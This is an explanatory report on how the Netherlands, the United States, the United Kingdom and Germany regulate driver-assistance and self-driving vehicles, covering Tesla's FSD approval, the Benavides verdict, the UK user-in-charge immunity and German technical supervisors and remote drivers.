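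RDW stresses that the car does not drive itself and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately, and RDW says they may not, for example, read a newspaper. Sensors check drivers' eyes and whether their hands are available. A driver who keeps ignoring the system's warnings temporarily loses the use of it.

ETSC wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked how a car can tell that hands are "available", whether one hand is enough, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months. It noted that research by the American insurers' institute had found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevents crashes beyond those that emergency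 braking and lane-keeping already prevent.

In June, after the Dutch minister had faced questions in parliament, RDW published a fuller account, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It describes more than 3,000 hours of RDW's own testing, over 1,000 test runs and an independent check of Tesla's statistics. Tesla must report monthly instead of annually. The explanation does not contain the evidence on driver monitoring that ETSC had requested, and RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release. RDW also weakened its safety claim, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

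By then nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available in the Netherlands, according to RDW, "without any relevant incidents". Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over that distance would produce about 0.1 deaths on average. A system several times as deadly as a human driver could therefore cover the same distance without a death.

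The approval process led Tesla to change the product. Several governments objected that drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. The original text of Regulation 171 forbids any standing margin above the limit, so Tesla presumably needed an exemption. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that Germany's transport ministry settled on 10 percent in talks with Tesla, reasoning that going slightly over the limit can help traffic flow. RDW approved the lower margin in early November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla also offered to rename the system, and RDW accepted the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which will appear on the car's screen and in the manual.

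EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France had been one of the system's main critics, but its transport minister said on 4 December that the country would vote in favour, after Tesla tightened the driver monitoring.

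### The American approach: sell first, investigate later

Tesla did not need approval from any American agency to sell Autopilot, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. NHTSA investigates if it suspects a defect. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas with the system on hit parked emergency vehicles.

In December 2023, more than two years later, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the country. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on the steering assistance outside controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulation 171 requires similar measures before sale.

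In April 2024, NHTSA published findings from its review of 956 crashes, 467 of which it had enough information to analyse. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part, and concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for how much the system let them do. Calling the misuse foreseeable implies that the manufacturer should have designed against driver inattention and cannot use it as an excuse.

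When NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and Tesla had made part of the fix optional and allowed drivers to reverse it. The agency has since also investigated Full Self-Driving. ETSC's letter mentions two federal investigations, one into whether the system detects when glare or something else has impaired its cameras, and one into traffic violations such as running red lights. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all, after 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep at the wheel.

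The American system has one real advantage in that NHTSA could study hundreds of actual crashes, whereas RDW had to estimate from tests how ordinary owners would behave after months of use. But American owners and the people around them bore the risk while the systems were tested in ordinary use. The two approaches also differ on how systems may be named. Regulation 171 bars manufacturers from describing a system to consumers in a way that misleads them about its abilities or level of automation, and UNECE adds in the introduction that marketing should avoid any term national authorities have deemed misleading.

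In the United States, the nearest equivalent came from California, whose DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to comply. In February 2026, about three and a half years after the accusation, it announced that Tesla had complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California and would keep its licences.

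### Benavides v. Tesla

If no regulator has approved a driver-assistance system in advance, a jury may be the first to decide how much of a crash was the manufacturer's fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

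McGee admitted that he had not been watching, and he settled with the families separately. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it on roads like this one, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

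On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, at $129 million. Under Florida law, each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault:

- McGee's share: 67 percent of $129 million, or $86.4 million. Tesla does not have to cover this.
- Tesla's share: 33 percent of $129 million, or $42.6 million.
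- Punitive damages against Tesla alone: $200 million, which the jury did not divide.

Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, almost three quarters of all the money awarded, although the jury thought McGee was twice as much to blame. The percentages of blame divide only the compensation for the plaintiffs' losses. Most of the total was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's conduct and deter it in future. Without them, a manufacturer whose customers take two thirds of the blame would pay a third of the cost of each crash, which a large company might find cheaper than redesigning its product.

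Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it planned to appeal. One verdict doesn't settle the law, and two California juries had cleared Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023. But a civil jury, like the one in Miami, can hold an inattentive driver mainly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay for building a car that made inattention easy. The criminal case against Vasquez in Tempe could only succeed or fail, so her conviction could not assign Uber a share of the responsibility for the crash.

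## The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act and the user-in-charge

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person behind the wheel of a car that has passed an official test is not legally responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. This rule avoids the situation that worried Norway's representative, in which hands-off driver assistance would leave a human legally driving a car that did nearly everything itself. The Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland, and its main provisions are not yet in force.

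Parliament based the Act on a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), contains most of the reasoning behind the Act.

### A test with no middle category

The Commissions started from the same research on monitoring that helps explain the Tempe crash. They thought the law needed a sharp line between driver assistance and self-driving because "humans either pay attention or they do not", even though a very good driver-assistance system may look to an engineer much like one that drives itself. If a person has been told they may look away, it is unfair to prosecute them for something they failed to see. So the Commissions recommended that a car count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives.

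Such a car may still issue a transition demand, which is a request that the user-in-charge take over within a set time. The Commissions distinguished being receptive to a transition demand from monitoring. They borrowed an example from SAE's guide to the levels of automation, in which a person can become aware of a ringing telephone without having monitored it. The demand must be clear and should include vibration as well as sound and light, so that deaf people who can drive today can also be users-in-charge.

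Other authorities expect more of the person in the seat. Under SAE's description of level 3, the user notices a burst tyre from the way the car handles and steers to the side of the road. French law requires the user to make way for emergency vehicles, an Australian commission has recommended a similar duty, and German law requires drivers of comparable cars to take over in "obvious circumstances". The Commissions rejected all of these approaches. Even attentive drivers tend to brake in panic when a tyre bursts, and 612 people died in incidents involving blowouts in the United States in 2019. A user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren.

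The Commissions also saw a danger that lawmakers might fill such lists with things the car cannot handle, rather than things a distracted person can notice, and that manufacturers could then blame users for the car's failures. Elish raised the same concern with the term "moral crumple zone". Under the Commissions' approach, a car that cannot cope with a flood or an ambulance has to recognise this itself and issue a transition demand.

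To pass the test in section 1 of the Act, a car must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Tesla's assisted driving system could not pass in the form that the Dutch authority approved, however well it drives, because its driver has to keep watching.

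### The company that answers for the driving

Section 3 lets the transport secretary authorise a single vehicle or a type of vehicle. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car passes the self-driving test, so a car could count as self-driving only on motorways. Section 2 requires a statement of safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

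Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. Under section 6, this company has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, good financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties.

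If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution, and the company responsible for the car is not prosecuted for the offence either. Instead, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. Under section 8, a single traffic infraction is enough to justify suspension. The Law Commissions wanted the regulator to focus on finding out what went wrong, since a software correction can prevent the same mistake in every car that runs it. Prosecutors can still charge the company if it misleads the regulator about safety or ignores a formal notice. France, by contrast, makes the manufacturer pay the fine for such an offence.

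Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victims of a car that was driving itself. They do not have to prove that anyone was at fault or wait for fault to be decided. In *Benavides*, by contrast, a Miami jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so section 12 provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator's control room staff cannot be users-in-charge because the Act requires a user-in-charge to be in the vehicle. The Commissions had considered extending the role to people standing within sight of the car, but some respondents doubted that a person outside could take over the controls properly. The Commissions came to agree, and added that someone who has got out may turn away and do something else.

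The Commissions put the duty on the organisation because a remote worker cannot guarantee their own training, equipment, network connection or workload. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout illustrates this, since none of the assistants on shift had decided how many colleagues they would have. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if it needs a remote worker to monitor it and intervene immediately, so a company cannot meet the test by moving the monitoring to a control room. The Commissions were at first willing to count some remotely monitored cars as self-driving, but changed their minds after consultation.

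### What the immunity covers

Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the user-in-charge and their liability. Under section 46, the car must have an authorised feature that calls for a user-in-charge, the feature must be on, and the person must be in the car and in a position to control it without actually doing so. Section 49 then treats that person as the driver for the purposes of all other legislation, and section 47 makes one large exception: the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. That removes liability for speeding, careless driving and dangerous driving, among other offences, but leaves most of a driver's other duties:

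- Fitness to take over: the user-in-charge must hold a licence, stay under the alcohol and drug limits, remain awake and stay in the driving seat.
- Use of screens: the user may watch a film on the built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a demand, but may not use a mobile phone.
- The vehicle: the user must have insurance and keep the car roadworthy. The Commissions included safety-critical software updates in this duty for now, and suggested that ministers should be able to move some of it to the company later.
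- The journey: the user pays tolls, loads the car safely, makes sure that children wear seat belts and reports accidents.

The Commissions discussed the case of a driver named Crossman, who set off with an unsecured load that fell and killed a pedestrian. The court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving. The Commissions thought a user-in-charge who did the same should face similar penalties, but for an offence with a different name. They wanted to give the public a simple message that nobody can be guilty of dangerous driving while the car is driving itself.

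Section 48 lists the exceptions to the immunity. The immunity ends with the transition period, which is the time a demand gives the user to take over. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user has chosen to leave. It also does not protect someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself when it should not. The Commissions gave the example of a user aiming a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that a system designed not to run in freezing weather would operate.

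French law goes further and protects drivers only if they followed the system's terms of use when they switched it on. The Commissions feared that this would encourage manufacturers to write ever longer terms, leaving users to decide whether rain was "heavy". If a car cannot cope with the rain, its self-driving system should not switch on.

A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended (section 51). That proof will depend largely on the car's data recorder, which logs the time of every activation and transition demand.

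### One journey, second by second

Britain has not yet decided how long a transition period should be. The closest to an international standard is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. If the user does not respond to a transition demand, the car must stop itself, but it may not normally begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the demand started. In a severe failure, it may begin at once.

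The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is available to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand. These alerts should soon wake a user who falls asleep.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at the speed limit of 70 miles an hour while the user-in-charge watches a film. The car detects roadworks that it cannot handle and demands that the user take control within a transition period of 10 seconds, but the user is slow to respond.

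| Seconds after the demand | Metres travelled | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | – | The car drives and the user watches the film | The company, to the regulator |
| 0 | 0 | The car issues the demand and the screen switches off | The company |
| 4 | 125 | The car must have intensified the warning by now | The company |
| 10 | 313 | The transition period ends, and the car alerts the user and starts to brake | The user, from this moment |
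| 12 | 368 | The user takes the wheel | The user, who is now an ordinary driver |
| 13 | About 390 | The user swerves and hits a car in the next lane | The user |

If the car had crashed at second 6, while it was still in control, the user would have committed no driving offence.

If the user had taken the wheel at second 8 and crashed at second 9, section 47 would still have offered some protection. It protects the user from liability for an offence that results from something the car did before the handover, unless the user then drove worse than could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes over. They first proposed to protect the user only if a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence, but they relaxed this test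 after the Bar Council and others called it too strict. One respondent pointed out that a person who looks up from something else and sees that a crash is about to happen is unlikely to drive at their best.

That protection has gone by second 13, because section 48 removes it for anything that happens after the transition period. Read literally, the section removes it even for someone who took the wheel promptly at second 8 and crashed at second 11. That person could still argue that they had not driven carelessly, but they would have no special defence to an offence that does not require carelessness, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

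If the user never touched the wheel, the car would stop in about 8 more seconds and 122 more metres, braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows. Its hazard lights would be on, and it might still be in a traffic lane. The Commissions thought the user could then be guilty of stopping unnecessarily on a motorway, and perhaps of careless or even dangerous driving. But the user regains the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unanswered demand. Once the user produces enough evidence to raise this point, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

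An inattentive user who ignores a demand to take control commits no offence if the car parks itself legally at the roadside. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered this flexibility sensible, because ignoring a demand matters less as cars get better at stopping. But the owner of a less capable car is more likely to be prosecuted for the same behaviour.

### How quickly people take over

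Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on what the person must do in that time. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the start of manual driving. Most people are fast by that measure. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 85 metres. The paper calls this the minimum time for a safe takeover, which is a mistake if many people take longer than the average.

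*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the average takeover times from 129 studies of cars at level 2 or above. The averages varied widely between studies, and studies with longer averages also found more variation between individuals. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some individuals could have been much slower than these averages, and that the people who crash are the outliers. The range mentioned earlier was 2 to 26 seconds. A 10-second limit would be ample for the fastest people in that range, but the slowest would exceed it by 16 seconds.

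Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device or doing something else that made them look away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

These results support the ban on phones and the Commissions' insistence on sound and vibration. They give less support for allowing films, because a built-in screen also takes the user's eyes off the road, although it goes blank when the demand comes. The effect of practice is a reason to train users-in-charge, which the government is considering.

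As Liang notes, the meta-analysis also found that people given more time to take over generally took longer and performed better. So takeover times in many experiments may be short partly because the researchers gave people little time, and a faster takeover is not necessarily better.

Drivers can take back the wheel much faster than they can regain awareness of the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes several experiments that varied the warning time. In one, people reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. In another, people were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' warning, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels 500 to 940 metres. A user could therefore take over within a 10-second deadline without knowing what was in the next lane.

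Regulation 157 deals with part of this problem. If the user only takes hold of the wheel after a demand, the car keeps control until it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A user who steers firmly enough can override it. Volvo's test-track experiment showed that drivers can look at the road without understanding what they need to do.

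### An immunity that ends at a bad moment

The user-in-charge therefore becomes responsible when they are probably least ready. They may have spent an hour watching films, and the car hands over because it has met conditions it cannot handle. Some people told the Commissions that taking over on the move might never be safe without much more than 10 seconds' warning, because long inattention tires people and their driving skills fade. A substantial minority wanted to authorise only cars that could get out of the traffic by themselves if nobody responded.

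The Commissions agreed that a demand must allow enough time to regain awareness as well as control. They did not set a figure because the evidence was too uncertain. They expected each company to justify its own transition period to the authorities, with data on how often users fail to take over. If the user does nothing, the car should at least come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The Commissions would not require it to leave the lane every time, since some British motorways use every lane for traffic and human drivers cannot always leave the lane either. Because the stop might not be completely safe, they wanted the law to give users a reason to respond. A user who failed to respond because of an unforeseeable heart attack would usually have a defence under existing law.

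Holding users responsible is reasonable when they ignore the alarm, because they were supposed to be awake and in the seat and had one simple task, far less than the constant watching that Uber demanded of Vasquez. It is harder to justify for someone who takes the wheel in time but doesn't yet understand the situation. A confused user may be safest leaving the wheel alone and letting the car stop, yet the Act makes that user answerable for the stop. It would be fairer if the immunity continued through any stop that the regulator had already accepted as safe enough.

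Who sets the transition period matters because a short one suits the company, whose responsibility for the driving then ends sooner. Section 7 requires only that the period be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then do so. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked whether to set a minimum, as Regulation 157 does, and whether different situations need different rules. It noted that a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems had no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their own figure.

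### What is in force

The official text of the Act, updated to June 2026, still marked the sections on authorisation as not in force. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government can authorise cars.

Passenger services are further ahead. The government consulted on permits for them between July and September 2025 and laid regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. In *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons counts the regulations among the first significant working parts of the Act and says they provide a legal basis for automated taxis and buses.

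The call for evidence on the rest of the framework, including users-in-charge and transition demands, ran from December 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026 the Department for Transport opened a consultation on the statement of safety principles, without which no car can be authorised (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS reported in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* that the draft had ten principles and that the consultation closed on 9 September. The government planned to consult on the drafted framework in the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*. CMS expects the whole scheme, including authorisation, to be working in the second half of 2027.

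In the meantime, the government keeps a list under the 2018 Act of cars that can safely drive themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car approved under Regulation 157 for use on British roads should qualify for the list after a review of matters such as whether it can follow British traffic rules. Listing a car brings it under the 2018 Act's insurance rules but does not give the person in the driving seat the new immunity from prosecution.

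## Germany's technical supervisor and remote driver

Germany is further along than Britain, having allowed driverless vehicles in regular traffic since 2021, provided that the authorities have approved both the vehicle and the roads it will use. It has defined the human roles in stages. In 2017 it defined a driver who may look away from the road, in 2021 a technical supervisor who can stop a driverless vehicle or approve its next manoeuvre, and in 2025 a remote driver who steers from a workstation.

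All three sets of rules mention the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. For a robotaxi, this is normally the operating company. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the keeper must pay when the vehicle injures someone or damages property, even if nobody was at fault. A few exceptions apply, chiefly force majeure.

Germany did not have to rewrite its compensation law to allow driverless cars, because victims could already claim from a vehicle's keeper without showing that a driver had made a mistake. It did change two details. The keeper's liability without fault is normally capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage, and both caps double when an automated system is driving. Keepers of vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from this liability, but not when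 the vehicle is driving itself. Otherwise, the exemption could have covered the slowest self-driving shuttle buses.

### The driver who may look away

Before 2017, a driver who relied entirely on an automated system would have breached the duty to pay constant attention to traffic. An amendment that year lets drivers turn away from the road and the controls while the system drives, as long as they use it for its intended purpose. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver.

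These drivers have to stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts them to, or when they notice, or ought to notice from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

The Law Commissions rejected the second duty for Britain. To see why, suppose that a car's manual rules out automated driving in heavy snow, and heavy snow begins to fall while the driver is answering emails, but the car gives no warning. A driver who looks up, sees the snow and goes back to typing has clearly breached the duty. If the driver never looks up, a court has to decide whether the snow was obvious to someone whom the law allowed to look away. Legal commentators warned in 2017 that this clause could leave a gap in responsibility and suggested clarifying it. The version in force in 2026 still does not define "obvious".

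The act also does not specify how many seconds a driver gets to take over. The car must give its warning with "sufficient" time in reserve, so a court would probably have to consult technical rules, such as the 10 seconds in UN Regulation No. 157, and perhaps research on takeover times.

After a crash, the driver is liable alongside the keeper unless the driver can prove they were not at fault. A driver who was reading while the system was on and received no warning has a good chance of proving this. But they don't have the kind of immunity that Britain plans for the user-in-charge.

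### The technical supervisor

European vehicle approval law always presupposed a person driving, according to the reasons for the 2021 bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) published. Germany therefore wrote national rules for driverless vehicles. A vehicle must be able to handle its approved area without a driver and without anyone monitoring it permanently, but it must still have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. A company can be the vehicle's keeper, but it has to appoint a person as supervisor.

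A supervisor's work usually begins when the vehicle stops. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a way to continue and sends data about the situation. The supervisor has these duties:

1. Assess the proposed manoeuvre, using the data from the vehicle.
2. Release the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
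3. Deactivate the driving system at once if the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
4. Assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and take steps to protect traffic if necessary.
5. Contact the passengers immediately whenever the vehicle has gone into a minimal risk condition, and do whatever is needed to make the scene safe.

None of these duties requires the supervisor to watch a vehicle that is driving normally. Both the supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the supervisor has an express duty to do so only after a signal. The list does not cover a supervisor who happens to notice a vehicle that is behaving dangerously but has given no signal. A court could still find the supervisor negligent for doing nothing.

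According to the law firm Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, the supervisor may approve manoeuvres, specify them, or deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering. Specifying a manoeuvre comes close to driving, and Koopman would probably count it as driving. As a safeguard, the act requires the vehicle to check the instruction and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. This check is a condition of approval in Germany, whereas in California Waymo describes a similar check as a feature of its own software.

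### Who may supervise, and how many vehicles

The detailed requirements are in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A technical supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle and supply a certificate of their criminal record. Anyone with more than three penalty points is disqualified.

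The supervisor may delegate work to helpers, which makes the engineering requirement much less strict in practice. Helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers who release manoeuvres also need the right driving licence.

Neither the act nor the ordinance's staffing provisions set a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. The keeper must guarantee that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, wording the Bundestag added to the bill in 2021. To get an area approved, the keeper must also prove that vehicles there can be deactivated and manoeuvres released at all times. The authority must revoke the approval if this is no longer possible.

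This is a sensible way to regulate staffing if the authority tests it under bad conditions. Suppose one supervisor is responsible for 20 vehicles and all of them stop in a power failure. If each call to the passengers takes two minutes, the people in the last vehicle wait 38 minutes for a contact that the law requires "immediately". A fixed limit on vehicles per supervisor could prevent this only if it were very low, but a regulator could ask the keeper to show how it would handle such a failure. The ordinance does not expressly require this test. When the authority judges whether an area is suitable, it must disregard unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure. That exclusion does not extend to staffing, but a keeper could argue that it should not have to staff for a citywide blackout.

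### The remote driver

Driverless vehicles developed more slowly in Germany than lawmakers had expected when they passed the 2021 act, and the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) came to see remote driving as another option. For example, a person could remotely take over a driverless vehicle that reached the edge of its approved area. The ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) sets the rules for remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires after five years.

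The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they are steering or ought to be. They may drive only one vehicle at a time and must observe the usual rules on driving hours and rest. The other main requirements are stricter than those for someone sitting in the car:

- Licence: the driver must be at least 21, work for the keeper as an employee, and have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break. The health standards are those for drivers who carry passengers, and more than three penalty points disqualify the driver.
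- Training: the keeper must train the driver on that vehicle, including how to handle delay, faulty images and the nausea that screens can cause. It must then check the driver's skills regularly, on the road or in a simulator.
- Workstation: it must be in Germany and stay in one place. For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead, and the driver cannot switch off the sound from around the vehicle. Drivers take a breath test before work. If they leave the seat, or ignore warnings to pay attention, the vehicle stops itself.
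- Connection: video and steering commands together may take no more than 0.2 seconds, or the driver has to slow down. At 0.25 seconds, for example, 50 km/h becomes 40. If the connection fails, the vehicle must come to a safe stop by itself.
- Area: the state authority must approve the roads in advance, using maps that show schools, level crossings and mobile coverage, among other things. Tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings need particular attention because the signal may fail. The speed limit for remote driving is 80 km/h everywhere.

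Some of these rules address driver inattention, the problem that Uber ignored in Tempe. The workstation must detect whether the remote driver is paying attention, and the vehicle must have automatic emergency braking. Remote drivers can also stay attentive more easily than someone supervising an automated system, because they steer the whole time.

The scheme is a trial. Each keeper must commission independent research into how its vehicles affect traffic and the remote drivers. There is very little published work on remote drivers' fitness for the job. A final report is due three years after the vehicle's registration, so the first cannot be due before December 2028. The ministry will then have less than two years to use the results before the ordinance expires.

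### One blocked lane, two kinds of responsibility

Suppose a broken-down van is blocking a robotaxi's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The robotaxi stops, switches on its hazard lights and proposes crossing the line. The supervisor speaks to the passengers, looks at the images and approves the manoeuvre. As the robotaxi pulls out, it hits an oncoming cyclist, whose injuries lead to losses of €7 million. In a second version, a remote driver is driving the robotaxi and decides to cross the line.

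| | The supervisor releases the manoeuvre | The remote driver steers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Liable without fault for the full €7 million, because the cap is €10 million | Liable without fault for €5 million, the ordinary cap |
| Person | Liable if the cyclist proves negligence | Liable unless they prove that they were not at fault |
| Manufacturer | Liable if a defect in the vehicle caused the crash | Liable if a defect in the vehicle or the remote-driving equipment caused the crash |
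| Insurer | Covers the keeper and the supervisor | Covers the keeper and the remote driver |

In both versions, the cyclist would normally claim from the keeper's insurer first. German law lets road accident victims claim directly from the insurer. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), amended both the compulsory insurance law and the Road Traffic Act. Keepers of driverless vehicles now have to insure the supervisor too, and the 2025 ordinance requires the same for remote drivers. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the insurer pays correspondingly less.

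The supervisor is not legally the driver, so the law does not presume that they were at fault. The cyclist would have to prove under general tort law that the supervisor was careless, for example by releasing the manoeuvre even though the van hid the oncoming lane in the images. Whenever a supervisor intervenes, the keeper must store data, including when the supervisor released a manoeuvre and what commands they sent. The cyclist can demand this data to support a claim.

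The act has the vehicle propose a manoeuvre when it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so lawmakers must have expected supervisors to release some manoeuvres that break one. Their test is whether the manoeuvre endangers traffic, which matters more than whether it crosses a solid line. However, the act does not expressly protect supervisors from prosecution, and one who carelessly released a fatal manoeuvre could face a charge of negligent homicide.

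The manufacturer has more to explain, because it made a binding declaration that the vehicle met the act's technical requirements, which include a system for avoiding accidents. The supervisor released the manoeuvre, but the vehicle planned and performed it and failed to brake for a cyclist in front of it. If a defect was the cause, the insurer can pay the cyclist and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Proving a defect in driving software may be difficult and expensive, but that is mainly the insurer's problem, because the cyclist has already been paid.

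The most important change with a remote driver is that the law presumes the person at the controls to be at fault. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* likewise says that under the ordinance the company operating the system is liable as keeper and the person steering is liable as a driver, although nobody is sitting in the vehicle. Crossing the line is now the driver's own traffic offence. Drivers will find it hard to show that they were blameless, but they might succeed if the picture froze just before the crash. The records would help, since the keeper has to store data, including the connection delay, from ten seconds before an accident until ten seconds after it.

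The cyclist is slightly worse off in this version. The higher caps apply only when an automated or autonomous system is driving, so the keeper's liability without fault is capped at €5 million. To get the remaining €2 million, the cyclist has to prove that someone was at fault. This looks like an oversight. Parliament doubled the caps for automation years before the ministry wrote the remote-driving rules, and a crash caused by a bad connection is as much a risk of new technology as one caused by bad software.

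### What the pilot projects have tested

Few vehicles have tested the supervisor's role in practice. In September 2026, the lawyer Kizilirmak wrote in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026) that German driverless projects were still mostly trials and pilots. Companies were already running more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China. Waymo had just announced that it would begin test drives in Munich and hoped to open a commercial service there in late 2027.

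Germany has been testing self-driving buses in public transport for nine years, and two former showcase projects have closed, according to *9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026). Moia, a Volkswagen company, is running self-driving shuttles in Hamburg in a project called Alike. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants larger model regions so that operators can move from testing to regular service sooner.

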